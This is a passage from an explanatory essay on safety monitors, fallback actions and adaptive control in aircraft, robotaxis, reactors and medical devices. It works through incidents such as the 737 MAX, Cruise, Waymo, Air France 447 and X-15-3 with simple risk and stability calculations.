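This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The event would count towards M₂ in the formula. Its rate is roughly a third of the value in the worked example, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. The ATSB found that the rate was within the certification limit for an event of this severity and that a worse outcome was very unlikely. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, after which the captain could recover. Airbus later redesigned the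 calculation so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB's *Safety issue*, 2011).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches but the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

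The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two fatal flights on which a sensor gave false readings. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read about 59 degrees higher, and all 157 people on board died. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, the Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash.

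Boeing had examined what would happen if MCAS acted needlessly and rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the tail movement and correct it immediately. In the simulator, Boeing reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause, but not a false sensor reading. A false reading also makes the control column shake as a stall warning and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews faced all of this at once, and the NTSB found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

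Boeing had underestimated c₂, the harm from an unneeded intervention, which depended heavily on the crew. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor error, but the crew switched off the electric trim and completed the journey. Designers who assume such a crew will accept many more false activations than designers who assume a confused one.

Boeing planned to correct both MCAS's judgement and its response. A US official told Congress that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved (Shepardson, 2019). The differences of 20 and 59 degrees on the two fatal flights would therefore have blocked it. However, comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, so a single sensor fault makes MCAS unavailable even if the aircraft needs it. Three sensors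 allow a majority decision, but Qantas 72 shows that the software that compares them can also miss a fault.

Investigators wrote about these four aircraft because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often monitors prevent accidents. They do show that the danger often lies in the sensors, the choice of condition to monitor or the assumed consequences of a mistake, where a low probability of imperfection in the monitor's own program offers no protection.

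### Monitors for learned perception

The monitors on these aircraft compared a few measurements with fixed rules. A car that uses a neural network to find pedestrians and lanes needs a monitor that can assess images, and that monitor is often a neural network too. Nobody can credibly claim that such a monitor has no faults, so a cautious assessor has to set PB1 to 1. The missed-failure term then becomes M₁ + FA, the same as without a monitor. Quasi-perfection does not help either, because these networks make errors far too often to qualify.

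A learned monitor can still be useful, but engineers need to measure what share of the perception system's actual failures it detects and how often it triggers when perception is working. Measuring the share of bad images it recognises is not enough. Both networks receive the same image, so the images on which the perception system fails may be the ones the monitor is most likely to misjudge.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, developed a monitor for degraded camera images. It looks for twelve problems, including fog, glare, motion blur and dirt on the lens, and estimates the severity of each from 0 to 1. It combines them into a health score by multiplying together a factor for each problem,

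(1 − severity)ʷ

where the weight *w* is larger for more dangerous problems. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7 to the power 1.84, or about 0.52. Image compression has a weight of 0.76, and the same severity gives about 0.76. Scores below 0.6 count as critical and could make the car hand control to the driver or stop, while those between 0.6 and 0.9 might only make it keep a longer distance.

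Aher trained the monitor on ordinary driving images with artificial degradation. Its health score was off by 0.064 on average, which is enough to change the response when the true score is near a threshold. An image with a true score of 0.62 could easily receive 0.56 and trigger the stronger response unnecessarily, while an error in the other direction could prevent a necessary response.

With a warning threshold of 0.8, the monitor also warned before a standard object detector failed. Across the seven problems that made the detector fail, the average lead was 0.47 severity units, with a spread of 0.25. This lead is measured in severity, not time, so how long the car has to respond depends on how fast the problem worsens. Mist that thickens over ten minutes would leave plenty of time, but mud that covers the lens in half a second would leave almost none.

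A long lead also means that the monitor warns while the detector still works. Fog has a weight of 1.3, so a severity of only about 0.16 lowers the health score to 0.8. If the fog gets no thicker, the car may drive for an hour under a warning although it can still detect everything it needs to. Slowing down a little would be a sensible response, but stopping would be unnecessary.

Degraded images are also easier to detect than unfamiliar ones. An overturned lorry in bright sunshine produces a clear picture, so a monitor that checks for fog and dirt should give it a high score even if the perception system has never learned to recognise such an object. In Aher's tests, the monitor transferred to real fog, rain and snow without further training, but all three were on its list of known problems.

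ARGUS, the simulated driving monitor that Wang and colleagues tested, checks the car's planned path rather than the quality of the camera images. It predicts the movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians for three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and unjustified stops. To reduce false alarms, it ignores a predicted collision if the time left before it is increasing. However, it locates other vehicles from the car's own camera images, so an object not visible in them may be missing from both the plan and the check.

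The takeover decisions achieved an F₃ score of 0.899, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the fraction *R* of necessary takeovers that the monitor made with the fraction *P* of its takeovers that were necessary:

F₃ = 10 × *P* × *R* / (9 × *P* + *R*)

The formula gives far more weight to missed takeovers than to needless ones, so very different monitors can have the same score:

| Necessary takeovers that the monitor made | Its takeovers that were necessary |
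|---|---|
| 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 100% | 47% |

A score of 0.899 therefore means that the monitor made at least 89% of the necessary takeovers, but the share of its takeovers that were needless could be anywhere from almost none to more than half. Neither this score nor Aher's average error gives the number of false alarms per hour, which the risk calculation requires.

That number matters because dangerous perception failures are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a car's perception once a minute, detects 95% of failures and triggers falsely in 1% of the other checks. If perception fails in one check out of 10,000, then 10,000 hours of driving contain 60 failures. The monitor detects 57 of them but also intervenes needlessly about 6,000 times, or once every 100 minutes. It lowers risk only if a needless intervention causes less than about a hundredth of the harm of a missed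 failure. Slowing down slightly might meet that condition, but stopping suddenly on a motorway probably would not.

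## Is there a safer action to switch to?

A correct alarm shows that a system's present behaviour has become dangerous, but it lowers risk only if the system can do something less dangerous instead. If a car's camera fails on a motorway, the monitor is right to trigger, but stopping suddenly can still cause a crash. The car may be in more danger standing in a fast lane than if it drove another 200 metres using its radar.

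### How long can the system stay stopped?

Stopping is the simplest response to trouble, and for a nuclear reactor it is usually a good one. In a reactor trip, control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. A needless trip costs the operator money but seldom harms anyone, so designers can set the reactor to trip on fairly weak signs of trouble.

After a trip, however, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, equal to about 6% of full power at first and about 1% some hours later. Pumps have to carry that heat away. At Fukushima in March 2011, three reactors tripped as designed when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for their cooling, and their cores melted.

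The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, also stores energy that has to be discharged when it stops. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, puts the energy stored in the magnets around its 27-kilometre ring at around 10 billion joules, equivalent to about 2.4 tonnes of TNT. When a protection system detects a problem, it can abort the particle beam and discharge the magnets along routes that engineers have prepared. Sakharov therefore argues that safety rules have to cover the transitions between states as well as the states themselves.

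Other machines cannot stay stopped for long. Bellman and colleagues compare a Mars rover, an insulin pump and a pacemaker. No single response suits all three, largely because they differ in how long they can safely do nothing and how soon help can arrive.

| System | How long it can safely stay stopped | Who can help, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Indefinitely, if cooling continues | Staff on site, at once |
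| Mars rover | Often for days, unless it has stopped somewhere dangerous | Controllers on Earth, after a radio delay of 4 to 24 minutes |
| Insulin pump | A few hours | The wearer, if awake |
| Pacemaker | Seconds, if the heart depends on it | An ambulance crew, in minutes at best |
| Airliner in flight | Not at all | Its pilots, at once |

The pacemaker and the airliner need a simpler mode to fall back on. If electrical interference hides the heart's own signals, many pacemakers ignore those signals and pace at a fixed rate. This is cruder than normal pacing, which adds a beat only when the heart misses one, but it keeps the wearer alive until a doctor can investigate. Bellman and colleagues consider recognising when to ask for help the most important challenge for such medical devices, and a fallback only has to stay safe until that help arrives.

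### Choosing the least harmful action

After an alarm, the system should choose the action with the lowest expected harm, given the signal it has received. For each action,

expected harm = (chance that the alarm is true × harm if true) + (chance that it is false × harm if false)

Suppose an insulin pump's sensor shows low glucose while the wearer is asleep. The pump can suspend insulin or continue. In this invented example, the harms are as follows:

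| | Reading is true | Reading is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend insulin | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | 10 | 0 |

Suspension does some harm even if the reading is true, because insulin already in the body keeps working. If the reading is false, the wearer's glucose rises through the night. Let *p* be the chance that the reading is false. The expected harm is then

suspending: 1 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p* = 1 + 2*p*

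continuing: 10 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 10 − 10*p*

The two are equal when 12*p* = 9, so the pump should suspend unless the chance of a false reading is above 75%. The threshold is this high because a missed low is much worse than a needless suspension. But when a monitor looks for rare failures, the chance of a false reading can easily be above 75%. About 99% of the interventions by the car's perception monitor in the earlier example were needless, and with the harms in this table it would be better to ignore them all.

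A milder response can change that result. Suppose the pump can also suspend insulin for half an hour and then check again, with a harm of 2 if the reading is true and 0.5 if it is false. If *p* is the chance of a false reading, this action's expected harm is 2 − 1.5*p*, the lowest of the three when *p* is between about 29% and 94%. At 75%, where the original two actions tie at 2.5, the short suspension has an expected harm of 0.875.

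The rule requires estimates of how likely each explanation is and how much harm each action would do. Either estimate can be badly wrong, as incidents involving two fleets of driverless taxis and an airliner have shown.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her roughly 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

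The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision in an analysis that Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' report. The car had detected something in the space ahead, and then a collision. To locate the impact, the software used tracking data from just before the collision. The woman was so low and so close that the relevant laser sensors picked up only her raised leg, and the software concluded that the impact was on the car's side. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the prescribed response to the side impact it had inferred was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already there, but because of a map error about the edge of the lane, the software treated the position as unacceptable and the car moved on.

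Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed. In terms of the decision rule, the car had a suitable action available but took a worse one because it misdiagnosed the collision.

Another self-monitoring check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the movement, so one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The car registered this as a loss of its own ability to drive and stopped, without ever identifying a person underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes, based on the investigation reports, that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. In this accident, one automatic response to a detected problem caused further injury and another limited it.

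The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that guarantees the lowest possible risk. The roadside may have been a good place to end up, but getting there was dangerous, which is Sakharov's point about transitions.

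The decision rule also shows how sure the car should have been that nobody was under it before it moved. Suppose staying put causes a harm of 1, from blocked traffic and the chance of being hit by another car. Pulling over causes no harm if nobody is under the car and a harm of 1,000 if somebody is. Pulling over is then better only if the chance of somebody being there is below 1 in 1,000. The software already treated any struck object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it had little basis for such confidence.

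The car could also have acted on better information if it had waited. Remote staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if the car blocks traffic.

Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the same situation. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025 on the basis of the recall. Cruise had stopped operating by then, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), so there is no long record of driverless service to show whether the new rule left cars standing in dangerous places.

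### When and where a car stops

Cruise also had a graded set of responses to faults in the car itself:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Carries on until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at a safe place by the roadside |
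| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a backup system and steers away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the fault, the less choice the car has about where it stops. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that designers should decide where the car will stop when they choose its hardware, because a car that has to keep driving after a fault may need more working parts than one that only has to stop. They cite Lee and colleagues (2024) as evidence that the timing and strategy of an emergency stop both affect safety after a fault. This finding means that emergency stops are not all equally safe, but it does not identify one that is best everywhere.

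The place matters because other drivers need room to react. In the analysis that Cruise released, Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs

30 × 2.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 + 75 = 150 metres.

If a driverless car has stopped just beyond a bend, where the driver behind can see it from only 100 metres away, that driver starts braking 25 metres short of it and hits it at √(30² − 2 × 6 × 25) ≈ 24.5 m/s, or 88 km/h. If the car had driven another 100 metres along a straight road before stopping, the driver behind could have stopped with 50 metres to spare.

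Whether the car should drive those extra metres depends on the fault. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on the way, and stopping near the bend gives it a 1 in 100 chance of being in an equally severe crash, driving on is clearly better. If the battery is on fire or the steering is failing, stopping near the bend may be safer.

The 2023 accident also shows that a slow stop can be harmful. Koopman notes that the car responded to the wheel slip with a gradual stop, although Exponent's analysis describes the stop as immediate. The car took about 3 seconds to stop from no more than 12 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in under 0.6 seconds. A gradual stop is sensible on a fast road with traffic behind, but here it prolonged the dragging.

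Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road so quickly. Two years later, another company's cars in the same city waited too long.

### The stalled Waymo cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis recognise a dark signal and treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

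They had little trouble for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator of passenger services that requests began to rise well above their usual level at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, so the total does not measure how often cars failed to handle a dark signal.

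A few badly placed stops can do serious harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that at least three cars obstructed the emergency services. These cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The authority also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figures show that this is the number of stops rather than cars.

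Each car's decision to wait may have been reasonable on its own, but problems arose because hundreds of cars relied on the same remote staff. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars with 20 remote workers, each of whom answers one request a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, the workers receive about 13 requests a minute and can answer them promptly.

Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a new request after every 30 minutes of driving. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 40 minutes to answer one request from every car. Each car therefore drives for 30 minutes and waits for 10. About 200 cars are stopped at any moment, although the number of requests per hour of driving has only doubled.

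Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and warns that an earthquake or flood could leave hundreds of stopped cars blocking rescuers.

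Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars more context so that they rely on their own judgement more often and send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but its effect on overall risk depends on how often remote workers used to stop a car from making a mistake. The length of any future queue also depends on how many remote workers Waymo has for each car, which the company declined to disclose at a city hearing in March 2026.

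### Handing control to a person

A Waymo car's software stays in control while the car waits for somebody to answer. When an autopilot disconnects, however, the pilots must take over a moving aircraft and may have only seconds to understand why it disconnected.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the computers detected inconsistent speeds and correctly treated them as unreliable. The autopilot and automatic thrust then disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

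The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The tubes cleared after about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. Everyone on board died when the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The stall warning may have added to the confusion. The computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose enough to restart the warning.

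The monitoring system correctly identified unreliable data, and giving control to the crew was the intended fallback. Other crews had kept control after similar failures. The same alarm can therefore lead to a minor disturbance or a fatal crash, depending on what the pilots do, which makes it hard to express the harm from a handover as one number in the decision rule. The BEA recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude and stall recovery. European regulators had already ordered airlines to replace the type of tube involved.

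Pilots learn to deal with unreliable speed readings by setting a known nose angle and engine thrust. Instead of disconnecting, an autopilot could in principle do the same for a minute, using the sensors that still work. Strong turbulence or a longer failure might still require the pilots to take over, but they would have more time to prepare.

People can also be the better fallback. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and might have prevented or softened the first impact by slowing down earlier. But a safety driver watches the road throughout the journey, unlike a remote worker, who joins after something has gone wrong.

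### Better fallbacks or none?

Supporters of adaptive behaviour can reply that these accidents call for better fallbacks, not for removing them. This is a strong reply, because removing them would hardly have helped. A Cruise car with no reaction to collisions might have kept driving. An autopilot that kept using false speed readings could itself have endangered the A330. Without remote help, Waymo's cars would have had to cross every dark junction unaided or stop at all of them. The glucose example also supports this reply, since a third action greatly reduced the expected harm in doubtful cases.

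Extra actions only help if the system chooses well among them. Cruise's car already had an emergency stop, but it needed a better rule for choosing when the diagnosis was uncertain. One such rule is to prefer the action that does least harm if the diagnosis is wrong and leaves other actions open. This rule favours staying still, because the car can still pull over five seconds later but cannot undo an injury caused by moving.

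A fallback can also fail in the conditions that trigger it, as braking did on black ice. The power cut that turned off the traffic signals also caused a surge of requests to Waymo's staff. On flight 447, ice left both the autopilot and the pilots without reliable speed readings, just as the pilots had to take over. Engineers can miss both problems if they test a fallback by failing one part at a time, or one car at a time.

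The reply is also easier to make after an accident. Cruise could describe the right response once investigators had reconstructed the collision, but designers need to find the right response before an accident happens. They may not find one for some conditions, such as the attack on a pacemaker that Bellman and colleagues describe. If the device can only shut down or carry on, its monitor can lower the risk only by alerting someone who can find a better action in time.

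## Does safety hold while the system keeps changing itself?

Engineers set the fallback behaviours of the Cruise and Waymo cars in advance. But an insulin pump that revises its dosing rule every night may, by next month, follow a rule that nobody has tested. Control engineers have worked on such systems, called adaptive control, since the 1950s. For simple machines, they can prove that the adjustments stay within limits, but each proof covers only the machine as the engineers modelled it.

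### A law that adjusts one gain

Let *x* be the rate at which an aircraft rolls and *u* the command to its control surfaces. In the simplest model,

d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x* + *u*

The designers know only that *a* lies between −1 and 1. If it is negative, a roll dies away by itself, and if it is positive, the roll speeds up. They want the aircraft to respond to the pilot's command *r* like an ideal aircraft, the reference model, whose roll rate *y* follows

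d*y*/d*t* = −3 × *y* + *r*

The controller sends *u* = *r* − *k* × *x*, where the gain *k* sets how strongly it opposes the current roll. Designers who knew *a* could set *k* to *a* + 3, and the aircraft would then behave exactly like the model. Since they don't know it, the controller adjusts *k* in flight, using the tracking error *e* = *x* − *y*:

d*k*/d*t* = γ × *e* × *x*

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the aircraft rolls right faster than the model, *e* and *x* are both positive, so *k* rises and the controller opposes the roll more strongly. If it rolls right more slowly than the model, *e* is negative and *k* falls.

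To show that this is stable, engineers combine the tracking error with the gain's distance from its ideal value, *k*\* = *a* + 3, in a single quantity:

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2γ)

The equations above give d*e*/d*t* = −3*e* − (*k* − *k*\*)*x*, so

d*V*/d*t* = −3*e*² − (*k* − *k*\*)*ex* + (*k* − *k*\*)*ex* = −3*e*²

The law has this form so that the terms with the unknown *k*\* cancel. *V* can never increase, so the error and the gain stay bounded, and the error shrinks to zero under any bounded command. For example, if *a* is −1, the ideal gain is 2. If the controller starts with a gain of 0 and no error, the gain can never be more than 2 away from the ideal, so it stays between 0 and 4 whatever the pilot does.

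The same calculation gives an error of at most 2/√γ, which is 2 when γ is 1 and 0.2 when γ is 100. Faster adaptation therefore looks better in theory.

### The lag that the model left out

Real control surfaces take a moment to move. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that the proof can fail when there is a small lag of this kind. The lag in the paper has the transfer function 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229), which delays slow commands by about 0.13 seconds.

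A simplified version of their example adds this lag to the aircraft with *a* = −1. If the gain is fixed, the behaviour of the whole loop depends on the roots of

*s*³ + 31*s*² + 259*s* + 229(1 + *k*) = 0

and the loop is stable as long as 31 × 259 is greater than 229(1 + *k*), which means a gain below about 34. A fixed controller with the ideal gain of 2 is nowhere near that limit, so the lag would hardly affect it.

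The adaptive controller can raise its own gain until the aircraft becomes unstable. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 oscillations a second, the delays in the control surface and the aircraft add up to half a cycle. Corrections meant to oppose the roll then arrive just as it has reversed, and reinforce it. If the pilot's command oscillates at this frequency, the aircraft responds a little, out of step with the reference model, and the product *e* × *x* is positive on average. The gain therefore rises, whatever its current value. The higher gain makes the aircraft respond more, which makes the gain rise faster. Once the gain passes 34, the oscillation grows even if the pilot lets go of the stick.

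In the original example the machine responded twice as strongly to each command, so the limit was about 17. A steady command of 0.3 plus an oscillation of amplitude 1.85 at 16.1 radians per second made the system unstable. Rohrs and colleagues also found that a small persistent disturbance in the measurements could cause instability even when the command was constant. The machine was stable without a controller, and the adaptation made it unstable.

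### A limit on the gain

The obvious remedy is to limit how far the gain can rise. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that one way of doing this, called projection, keeps the system bounded under any bounded command, for a stated class of omitted dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. They note that most earlier answers to Rohrs were qualitative, held only near certain starting conditions, or needed a command varied enough to keep revealing the machine's behaviour.

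Projection uses an inner and an outer limit on the size of the gain, say 9 and 10. Below 9, the adaptive law works as before. Between 9 and 10, the rule multiplies any outward movement by

(10² − *k*²)/(10² − 9²)

This factor is 1 at the inner limit, about 0.51 when the gain is 9.5, and 0 at the outer limit of 10, so the gain can approach 10 but never pass it. This proof concerns only a number in the controller's memory, so unlike the earlier proof, it holds however the aircraft behaves.

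The choice of limits does depend on the aircraft. The inner limit has to be above 4, since that is the ideal gain when *a* is 1, the most unstable aircraft the designers allow for. The outer limit has to be low enough for the loop, lag included, to be stable at that gain for every permitted value of *a*. With the lag from the Rohrs example, that means below about 26. (A further condition concerns the width of the strip between the two limits.) Slower control surfaces narrow the choice:

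| Delay of the control surface | The limit must be above | The limit must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 seconds | 4 | 26.2 |
| 0.39 seconds | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.66 seconds | 4 | 2.7 |

In the last row, no limit meets both conditions. The middle row is perhaps more worrying in practice, because a limit of 10 is sound for the original surface, but if damage made the surface three times slower, the gain could rise into the unstable range without exceeding that limit. So the designers need to know how bad the part they left out could be, even though they don't need to know *a* exactly.

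The theorem also establishes less than the original proof did. It shows that the error stays finite, but not that it shrinks to zero or stays small enough for the wings to survive.

### The X-15-3 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened in a much older design, the X-15, an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, some of them into space. Its control surfaces were almost useless in the thin air at the top of a flight and very effective a minute or two later. Pilots selected the controller gains in two of the three aircraft. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

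NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's controller raised its gain until the control loop began a small, fast oscillation, a sign that the loop was on the verge of instability. The controller then tried to hold the gain near that point by measuring the size of the oscillation. It therefore sought out the stability limit that projection is meant to keep a system away from, and relied on a monitor to detect that limit.

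During re-entry, the X-15-3's adaptive controller damped out the aircraft's swings earlier than fixed controllers did, before the forces built up, and NASA judged the X-15-3 superior for flights out of the atmosphere. The designers also didn't need accurate aerodynamic data. Technicians once coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material, and the aircraft handled as before. In the simulator, the aircraft handled acceptably with the controller even when its aerodynamic properties made it impossible to fly unaided.

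The search for the edge was less reliable. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands often drove the gain too low. Large, slow signals could also fill the system's electrical range and hide the fast oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain could go too high. This was a missed failure (Type 1) inside the adaptation. On two flights, pitch control used up all the movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll, and the pilot briefly lost roll control.

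On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 on its 65th flight. The slides *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft drops from its carrier plane at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
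| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, too far, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in a steep, upside-down dive |
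| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller starts to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams was killed. The causes fall into two groups, those that led to the spin and those that prevented a recovery from the dive.

The spin had mostly other causes. Nobody had required the experiment's motor to be tested under flight conditions before it was installed. One instrument had two display modes, and Adams appears to have steered as if it were in its usual mode when it was in the other. Ground staff had seen erratic data and heard about the warning lights, but they told him he was in good shape 36 seconds before he reported the spin. The controller also contributed, because it used the thrusters only intermittently during the disturbance. The original investigators also suspected vertigo, but Barshi and colleagues found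 no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces how electrical, control and instrument failures together influenced his decisions.

The controller played a much larger part in the dive. Adams had already recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet. The tail surfaces then moved at their limit of 26 degrees per second, too slowly to follow the controller's commands. NASA attributed the break-up to the loss of damping and effective control, which let the aircraft's motions continue until the forces exceeded its strength. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to loads that the oscillation itself produced. In both accounts, the controller was the immediate cause. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and this oscillation would probably not have happened if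 Adams had switched the adaptive system off when he took direct control, as the procedure required.

A simple switch-off could therefore have removed the danger, but an overloaded pilot had to remember it. Barshi and colleagues also think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had abandoned the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

The accident is better evidence of how adaptation can fail than of how often it does. X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so a single fatal accident would have had a 33% chance of happening to it even if the type of controller had made no difference. It also flew the programme's highest mission, so its flights may have been riskier for other reasons. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the only aerospace flight accident up to then in which a vehicle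 with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew. How reassuring that is depends on how often crews have flown such vehicles.

### Would a newer controller have saved the aircraft?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe a 2008 simulation of the flight that used a reconstruction of the MH-96 controller. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near its highest point and went into a spinning dive, while the controller's gain oscillated.

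They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combines a conventional controller, with settings calculated in advance for many flight conditions, and an adaptive part that adds corrections. The adaptive part follows a law from the same family as the one for the rolling aircraft, with a proof that uses a similar quantity *V*. Unlike the simple law, the new design also accounts for control surface limits. When a surface has reached its limit, the aircraft falls behind its reference model however good the gains are, and a controller that keeps adapting to that error will change the gains even though they didn't cause it. The new design estimates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest. Under the same simulated failure, the aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre.

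Dydek and colleagues concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, but their simulation only makes it plausible that the final oscillation was avoidable. They chose an 80% loss on one surface as a disturbance that could explain the crash, and the simulation did not reproduce some real events, such as the excessive wing rocking and Adams's recovery from the spin. It also replaced the pilot with a simple automatic loop that always steered back towards the planned path, whereas Adams, with a misleading display, was apparently steering away from it. The simulation therefore cannot show that a better adaptive law would have made up for what happened in the cockpit and the control room.

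Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), again examines the accident through "how and what if" scenarios, and describes a controller that uses scheduled settings and allows for the limits of the control surfaces. In this modern design, engineers work out most of the response beforehand and the adaptive part corrects what is left, so adaptation has a smaller role than it had in the MH-96.

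### Learning to fly

NASA has since tested a more ambitious kind of adaptation. Engineers normally spend months in wind tunnels and test flights measuring how a new aircraft responds. In the Learn-to-Fly project, a small drone builds its own aerodynamic model in flight and redesigns its controller to match. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes the part of the system that has to keep the drone flying while the model is still poor.

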